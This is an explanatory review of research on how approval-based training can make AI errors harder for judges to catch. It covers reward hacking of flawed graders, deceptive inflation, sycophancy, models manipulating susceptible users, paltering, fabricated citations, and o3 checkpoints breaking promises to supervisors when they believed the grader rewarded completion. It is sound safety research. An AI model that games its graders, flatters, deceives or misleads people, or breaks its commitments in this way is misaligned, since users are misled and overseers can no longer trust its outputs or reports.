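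Fresh data can also change the result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from the outputs users pick, while those outputs gradually change what users like. If training relies entirely on those picks, whichever type of output has an early advantage eventually dominates. If enough reference data is mixed in, the process reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts. In the worked example with hidden errors at 0.95, replacing just over 5% of each round's outputs with known correct answers would be enough to eliminate the hidden errors. The judge in the example can't tell which answers are correct, so they would have to come from someone who can.

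### How training differs from selection

Selection only changes the shares of the types of answer that already exist. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. There is some evidence that real training is similar: *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining.

Training adjusts parameters that all of a language model's outputs share, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of many others, including some that the model had almost never written. A model rewarded for good answers that sound confident can therefore learn to sound confident in bad answers too.

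Another weed shows the difference. Farmers in India began planting purple-leaved rice so that they could recognize green-leaved wild rice and pull it up. According to *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification*, this worked for no more than about 20 years. The weeds crossed with the crop and acquired its purple-leaf gene, so farmers could no longer rely on color to identify them. Weeding by color then helped the gene spread among the weeds, because it removed the green plants and left the purple ones.

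In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw language models acquire new behavior of this kind. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a program as the judge because a program can compute the true answer. Then they planted flaws in the program. One version rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

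Planted false positives did more damage. When the program accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented result, rather than simply inserting the word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound judge. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. Another version accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, after which almost every answer earned the reward and the model had little left to learn from.

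To explain why one word was so much worse than another, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training: how often the model already used a phrase, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, which they call the phrase's *conditional advantage*. Common phrases that tended to appear in bad answers led to collapse, while rare ones died out. Phrases that tended to appear in good answers spread along with those answers and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

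The judge's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the judging program accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This made fewer wrong answers acceptable, yet training turned out worse, probably because it now pushed the model steadily in one direction. These were planted flaws in simple arithmetic, and human judges have subtler weaknesses. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a judge by its average accuracy on outputs from before training.

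### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may miss an error for lack of time or knowledge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates another reason, that the judge sees only part of what the system did. This is increasingly common, since an AI assistant may run dozens of commands in the background and show the user only a short log.

In their model, a system passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ whose true value to the judge is $G(\vec{s})$. The judge sees only observations, forms a belief about which states might have produced them, and rates the expected value under that belief, called the apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$. The judge is otherwise close to ideal, with fixed goals and only random noise in their choices. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then learns the apparent value instead of the true one and trains the system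 to maximize it.

The judge can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $E^{-}$ the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues compare the trained system with one that is truly optimal, averaging over everything each system does, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained system has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
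- *Overjustification*: the trained system has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value. It pays a real cost to make its good work visible, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that no behavior is both the best-looking and truly the best. A system that is optimal by the standards of RLHF must then show at least one of the two failures. On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation ($E^{+}$) minus underestimation ($E^{-}$). Moving from the best behavior to the best-looking behavior raises the apparent value and lowers the true one, so this difference grows, which can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

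If approval rates are used as the measure of apparent value, the theorem covers the worked example in which hidden errors have an approval rate of 0.95. It doesn't cover the example with equal approval rates, because a model that gave only correct answers would look as good as any other in that case.

In one of the paper's simulations, a system has to install NumPy, a software package. The default log records only errors, so it is empty whether the installation succeeds or the system skips it. When the simulated judge was 90% sure that an empty log meant success, RLHF trained the system to skip the installation. When the judge was only 10% sure, RLHF trained the system to print a long log that the judge would rather not have seen. In both cases the best choice was to install the package with the default log, so a more suspicious judge changed the failure but didn't prevent it.

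Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling the learning algorithm exactly what the judge could see and believed. This led to the best behavior in three of four simulated settings, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the system could turn off error messages before it tried to install something. A successful installation looked the same to the judge with the messages on or off, so no number of ratings could reveal how much the judge minded the system turning them off. The fix also depends on knowing the judge's beliefs, which nobody does for a real person.

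### Four kinds of error, and the question of intent

The same wrong answer can get past a judge for quite different reasons.

| Kind of error | Why it gets past the judge | Effect of more approval training | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | It becomes rarer | Another look |
| Shared by human and machine | The case is hard for both | Little change, as the verdicts carry no information about it | A judge with different knowledge |
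| Shaped by training | Training has favored whatever gets it approved | It grows if judges prefer it to correct answers | A judge whose verdicts played no part in training |
| Intended deception | The model aims to mislead the judge | Unclear, as the model may behave well whenever it expects a check | Possibly only a check it can't recognize |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of flawed automatic judges, found that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model that started at about 5% on a set of mathematics problems reached 76% with accurate verdicts and 72% when the judge reversed its verdict on 40% of the questions. Errors that the judge shares with the model do more harm. When researchers replaced the answer key with mistakes the model tended to make, the loss averaged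 1.5 points with a tenth of the key wrong and 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Collapse came mainly from errors that the model could find and reproduce, sometimes even when the initial error rate was low.

None of this requires a model to want anything. The selection rule contains shares and approval rates but no term for what a model believes about its judge. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation only in terms of apparent and true value, so a system can meet the definition without aiming to deceive. Similarly, *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes weeds as the unintentional result of the process that produced crops.

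A model's intent still matters for what happens after training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that very different motives can all score well in training. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, or pursue some unrelated long-term goal. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over behavior that scores well without any thought of reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use the model.

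An error shaped by training depends on the judge who did the selecting. The barnyard grass that mimics rice never became widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Biologist Kenneth Olsen, quoted by Washington University in St. Louis, guesses that this is because American farmers rely on machines, so looking like rice gives a weed little advantage. A model that intended to deceive might notice a change of judge and adjust its behavior right away, which a plant can't do, so evidence about errors shaped by training gives only limited reassurance about intended deception.

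### Does approval training not also make outputs better?

Selection by approval often reduces the overall error rate. In the worked example, the share of wrong outputs falls from 30% to 12.5%, so a user has good reason to prefer the trained model. Rad and colleagues argue that as long as $J$ stays positive, noise in the verdicts affects only how fast a model learns, not where it ends up. They added artificial noise to the rewards while training a small model to write Python programs. As they had predicted, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

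*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that the judge's errors had small effects. When the automatic judge passed 5% of wrong programs and failed 5% of correct ones, the trained model's best score on unit tests was 0.892. With both rates at 30%, it was 0.869. With both at 50%, when the verdicts carry no information, it was still 0.781. Much of the score must then come from something other than the verdicts, perhaps the model's starting ability or the choice to report each run's peak. The errors were also random, so they had no pattern for the model to exploit.

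Real judges' blind spots can be harmless too. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study in which incomplete tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. This roughly matches the worked example's prediction for judges who like hidden errors and correct answers equally. However, the survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The judges were programs or other models, so we can't tell from the survey how human approval behaves.

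Training can improve a model's outputs while weakening the check on them, as the worked example shows. Before training, accepting only what the judge approved would cut the error rate from 30% to 17.1%. In the limit, 12.5% of outputs are wrong, whether we count all of them or only the approved ones. The judge still rejects one output in ten, but this works no better than rejecting one in ten at random. If hidden errors are approved at a rate of 0.95, approved outputs eventually become slightly more likely to be wrong than outputs overall. A hospital or bank that relied on the improved model alone would be better off than before. If it also relied on human review to catch the remaining errors, it would be depending on a check that training had made ineffective.

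## Does training on approval make models harder for people to judge?

In theory, training a model on human approval can improve it while the people who check it get worse at catching its mistakes. To test this, researchers need to show people a model's answers from before and after approval training, without telling them which is which. The questions must have known answers so that researchers can score both the judges and the model. Wen and colleagues did this for reading and programming in a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their study is probably still the most direct test, but flaws in how they trained their models change what the results mean.

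### Judging one model before and after training

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). It chose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which answer was right.

The reading judges were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage that long. The programming judges were ten students, who had the ten-minute limit mentioned earlier. Both groups were probably better than the average annotator, because Wen and colleagues had tried out 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly, agreed blindly with the model or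 submitted what looked like ChatGPT's answers. They also paid readers $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the reward was the proxy described earlier, passing the two simplest tests. The language models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

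The judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
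| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On those questions, people accepted the new version's wrong answers much more often than the old version's, so the rate did not rise just because the easier mistakes had disappeared.

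The judges kept up their effort when checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of judges in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. Readers also became surer of their mistakes, more often marking a wrong answer as right with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly reported no more than 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

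As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on correctness itself, so that a program earned the reward only if it passed every test. Judges assessed 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the harm came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the reading task, however, the control training did not reward good explanations, so they were generally unconvincing and readers often chose "unsure".

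### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. When asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The earlier version gave a loose explanation, while the trained version produced what looked like long quotations from the passage, with named researchers and a figure of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A judge agreed with the trained version because of the "statement and statistics". Even if genuine, the figures would not have supported the answer, because they were about national economies rather than publishers' income.

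The earlier version also contradicted itself, sometimes defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. Judges could catch that without looking at the passage. The trained version defended the same answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

In the programming task, the earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. The trained version's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one case the two versions' programs were about equally bad, passing 34.2% and 44.7% of the full set of tests, but the earlier version's program failed the judge's first test while the trained version's passed all three.

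The worse program sometimes looked better to judges. On a problem about sums in a list, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, while the trained model's passed 26.8%. The earlier model put its main logic in a short function called "check", where a judge could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote confusing nested loops with no such functions, so the judge had to rely on tests, and the program passed the tests the judge used. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

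A technical check also failed. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On Wen and colleagues' model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. This is consistent with training having shaped the errors without any aim to deceive, but it is weak evidence because a probe can also fail if it was trained on the wrong examples.

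### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code for these experiments. They found that neither the language model nor the reward model had the information it needed for the reading task.

The reward models scored the question, the two answers and the argument without access to the story. They couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training set and 86.4% of the validation set did not. With so little information, a model can't learn to be right very often, though it can learn to guess and make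 the guess sound good. The starting model already seemed to be guessing, since it answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original study. Next they gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, and switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also revised the prompts to have the language model reason before answering and to warn the reward model about unverified quotations. After these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward and passed 70%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%.

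In one more run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, yet it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the revised prompts were enough to stop the hacking. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

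The rerun covered only one of the three settings. In it, "reward hacking" meant that reward rises while accuracy falls, which is different from errors becoming harder to catch. In the worked example of selection, errors became harder to catch even though accuracy rose. More than a quarter of the retrained model's answers were still wrong, and no people judged them. The rerun gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF raises approval without improving correctness, but it doesn't show whether people would catch the remaining errors.

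The problems in the programming task were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be hard to read for reasons unrelated to the judge. But Chandna and colleagues think these flaws probably don't explain most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned limiting the information. They also point out that judges in the earlier experiments the setup was meant to imitate had extra help, including a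 tool that verified quotations.

The reply is a reasonable defense of an experiment on weak supervision, but the paper described its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline". A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would treat that as a bug. The reading task still supports a narrower claim, that training can produce wrong answers that fool people who have the source in front of them if the reward depends on how persuasive an answer is and not on whether it is true. That situation does arise, for example when a rater sees only a short log of what an AI assistant did.

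The programming result is more convincing. Its reward was openly described as an imitation of how the students checked code, and training on the full set of tests had much weaker side effects. Still, the rise of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate was measured on small models from 2023, so it is not a usable estimate for current ones.

### Evidence from annotators

Researchers had found signs of the problem in annotators' choices well before this dispute. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that annotators in preference data released by Anthropic were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. They also found that training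 language models to score well on models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues note that the prompt told the model to deceive them. The test showed that people can be fooled, but not that ordinary training teaches a model to fool them. A person who holds a mistaken belief is likely to miss a sycophantic error that agrees with it, though someone who doesn't share the belief may see the error at once.

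Annotators may not know their own preferences well, either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences after they had compared two texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, yet the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, picking the answer with the highest reward was no better than picking at random, even though the reward scores kept rising. Random mistakes mostly weaken training, so annotators' mistakes would have to lean in one direction to make the model's errors more convincing, as they do with sycophancy.

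An October 2026 experiment with human readers found no effect of preference training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in three stages. The first stage used conspiracy websites, which stopped the model refusing requests to be persuasive, and the second used persuasive arguments. The third was preference training on pairs of arguments, in which the winner was the one that had changed people's opinions more. The researchers then measured the opinions of 835 people before and after they read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny.

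The model was 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive after the second stage than after the first. The preference stage added only 0.03. This is evidence against the idea that any training on people's reactions makes a model more convincing, but it is weak evidence. With about 167 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The opinions may also have been hard to shift, since GPT-4's texts changed them no more than a neutral text did. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people caught errors.

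*PRISM-X* (2026) had 530 people compare an ordinary model with versions fine-tuned on human preferences, including one adjusted to each person's own earlier ratings. Participants gave their preferences and the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, both of which measure approval rather than correctness.

### Evidence from users

Unlike annotators, users act on the answer and may later find out whether it was good, but they usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down long before then.

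The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case outside a laboratory. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because automated evaluations and trials with users looked good. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that point in the process.

This case is good evidence that a company can release a model with a serious fault because users approve of the model. It is weaker evidence that approval training makes faults hard to see, because the flattery was obvious to the public within days. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding thumbs-up ratings, which was only one of several changes.

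Experiments on validation suggest why users' ratings would push a model that way. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, and that participants preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor posing as a typical user would probably find nothing wrong with such a model. Further safety training, or using an AI judge to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but made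 the manipulation subtler in others.

Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment. This is not a contradiction, because Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback can teach models to mislead. They doubt only that the reading experiment shows how much this happens with annotators.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 200 real people in a simulated shop. Each had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only a chatbot could see the products' features. Two versions of the chatbot were trained on ratings from a larger language model playing the shopper. For one version, the model gave its ratings straight after the conversation. For the other, it gave them after seeing some of the consequences of the purchase.

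Right after the conversation, participants rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the version trained on immediate ratings but stayed at 3.71 for the other. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision on a scale from −1 for buying a product without the required feature, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for buying the cheapest product with the feature. The averages were −0.16 and 0.43, so people using the version trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average to buy nothing.

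Participants' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen when they used the version trained on such ratings, but did when they used the other version. A company that monitored the first version through those ratings would have learned almost nothing about the quality of its advice.

The participants did not try the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so the human results don't show that training on immediate ratings made it worse. The simulated results suggest that it did, because the shoppers' scores fell as training went on. The experiment's design also made every false claim a hidden error, since shoppers could not look up a feature before they bought.

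Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared this kind of chatbot before and after training on immediate ratings, with an AI judge classifying its claims. The share of conversations in which it claimed that the cheapest product had the desired feature rose in all three conditions:

| What the chatbot's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
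| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose half the products have the feature and the chatbot's information is complete. Before training, a claim that a product has the feature would be right 88% of the time. After training, such a claim would be right 59% of the time, not much better than ignoring the chatbot. A shopper who had learned to trust these claims from the earlier version would be badly misled by the new one.

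Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that training mainly loosened the link between those beliefs and the model's claims, rather than simply making it lose track of the facts. The most harmful tactic after training was *paltering*, making statements that are literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The loss linked to paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 points on the shopping score. Checking facts one by one is a poor defense against paltering, because each statement may be true.

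### Evidence from automated graders

Developers now do much of their training with automated graders, so human approval may not be responsible when a released model produces convincing errors, such as fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 legal, scientific and medical questions to 12 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models with only pretraining and 56.7% in those with later training.

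Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the later versions but not in the original pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Naboulsi also built a simple grader that scored surface features of citations without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources.

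A developer who used such a grader would reward fabrication, but the study doesn't show that any developer did. The later models may just have been better at following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. An AI judge with web search decided which citations were fake and sometimes failed to confirm real ones, so some of the fabrication rates may be too high. No people judged the answers. A made-up citation is a hidden error unless the reader looks it up.

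In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, which they call *reward-seeking*. Selection by approval does not require a model to do this.

Because different motives can produce identical behavior in training, the researchers looked for reward-seeking by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI models behaved, so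 the copies had no behavior to imitate.

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

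Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's preference influenced models more as training went on, while how they handled conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little. However, the evidence for this increase was mixed on two of the four main sets.

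This breaks the non-adversarial assumption more directly than selection alone does. An error produced by selection stays in place until more training changes it, but here new beliefs about the grader changed how often the model broke its word, without any new rewards. The 9% figure would look reassuring in an honesty test, but the same model could be far less honest if it believed that nobody was rewarding honesty.

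The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because both kept mentioning honesty. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and a model trained mainly on human ratings might respond differently to its beliefs about a person.

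## Can the judge still rely on explanations and stated confidence?

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right can still consider the system's explanation and stated confidence. The classic design advice is to show people how the system reached its answer and how sure it is. Researchers call this transparency, which *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes as the extent to which an agent's workings and decisions are apparent to the operator. The article cites an experiment with a simulated drone swarm in which trust built on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust built on transparency led to more correct rejections.

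*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, found mixed results for transparency. In one study, people trusted an AI program more when they could see how it decided. In another, which simulated a military search for targets, the degree of transparency made no significant difference. A good display should lead people to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, not simply to trust the program more.

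### What makes a display useful

A display can do that only if it varies with correctness. Write $d$ for whatever the judge sees, such as the words "I'm certain". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid d)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(d \mid \text{right})}{P(d \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If the model writes "I'm certain" equally often with right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the words.

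Like a person's trust, a model's confidence can be well calibrated and still lack resolution. If a model is right 80% of the time and always states 80%, its confidence doesn't help a judge choose which answers to check. A model that states 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is overconfident, but a judge who knows this pattern could catch every error. Researchers measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

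*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people responded sensibly to hedges that accurately marked an AI partner's errors, but the system couldn't place hedges that accurately itself. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns that the AI got wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges landed on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically significant.

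### How approval can break the link

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. It uses confident wording for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and hedges the rest. Raters prefer confident wording by the same margin whether or not the answer is right, so training multiplies the odds of confident wording by the same factor, say ten, in both cases.

| | Before training | After training |
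|---|---|---|
| Right answers with confident wording | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong answers with confident wording | 40% | 87% |
| Confident answers that are right | 82% | 72% |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 56% | 70% |
| Wrong answers that carry a hedge | 60% | 13% |

After training, a confident answer is hardly more likely to be right than the model's average answer. A hedge is a stronger sign of error than it was before training, but a judge who checks only hedged answers would now check 13% of the errors, down from 60%. In the formula for ideal RLHF training with $\tau = 1$, a reward gap of 2.3 points in favor of confident wording is enough to cause these changes.

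*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also marked down expressions of doubt, though they didn't favor expressions of certainty. Models trained with RLHF used more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite.

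*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and found that every reward model it tested tended to prefer answers with high scores. Because the scores were random, this preference had nothing to do with correctness.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the hedge came before the right answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

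Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedging without retraining them, by finding the direction in their internal activity that corresponds to hedging and subtracting it. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. So the models seem to have contained some information about their own mistakes, which the bias had hidden.

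### Confidence after training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Based on the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence in each option in turn as a percentage, including the wrong ones, and the calibration error for these stated percentages rose from 39 points to 61. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in calibration error came from preference training.

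In the same experiments, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Users may therefore get a more cautious estimate by pasting an answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, did separate the training methods, though they measured token probabilities rather than anything a user would read. They trained copies of one small model on the same data in three ways:

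| | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results from Xie and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward and preference training make confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under every method, and reinforcement learning left the AUROC unchanged. Only preference optimization lowered the AUROC, mostly because of a drop from 0.773 to 0.629 on grade-school mathematics. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can restore the reliability of confidence than that the other methods reduce it.

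Human approval is not the only suspected cause of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence follows from the structure of reinforcement learning that rewards a whole answer for being correct, even when a program checks the answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), such training raised accuracy but left most confidence values near 1, where they had been before. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the open model Tülu 3 through supervised, preference and automatically checked training, and attributes an increase in confident errors to all three stages. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence to incentives, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a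 mark more on average than admitting uncertainty.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing and state their confidence. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The models differed reliably in average confidence, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had answered. This was a single, unusual task, and stated confidence could be more useful on factual questions.

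Preference training can also make a model hedge more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training on an AI judge's ratings had this effect on a model that describes images. On one benchmark, its uses of "seems to be" and similar phrases rose from 82 to 315. Whether training increases or reduces hedging evidently depends on what the judge prefers. More hedging is not an improvement in itself, because hedges that appear equally often in right and wrong answers are as uninformative as uniform confidence.

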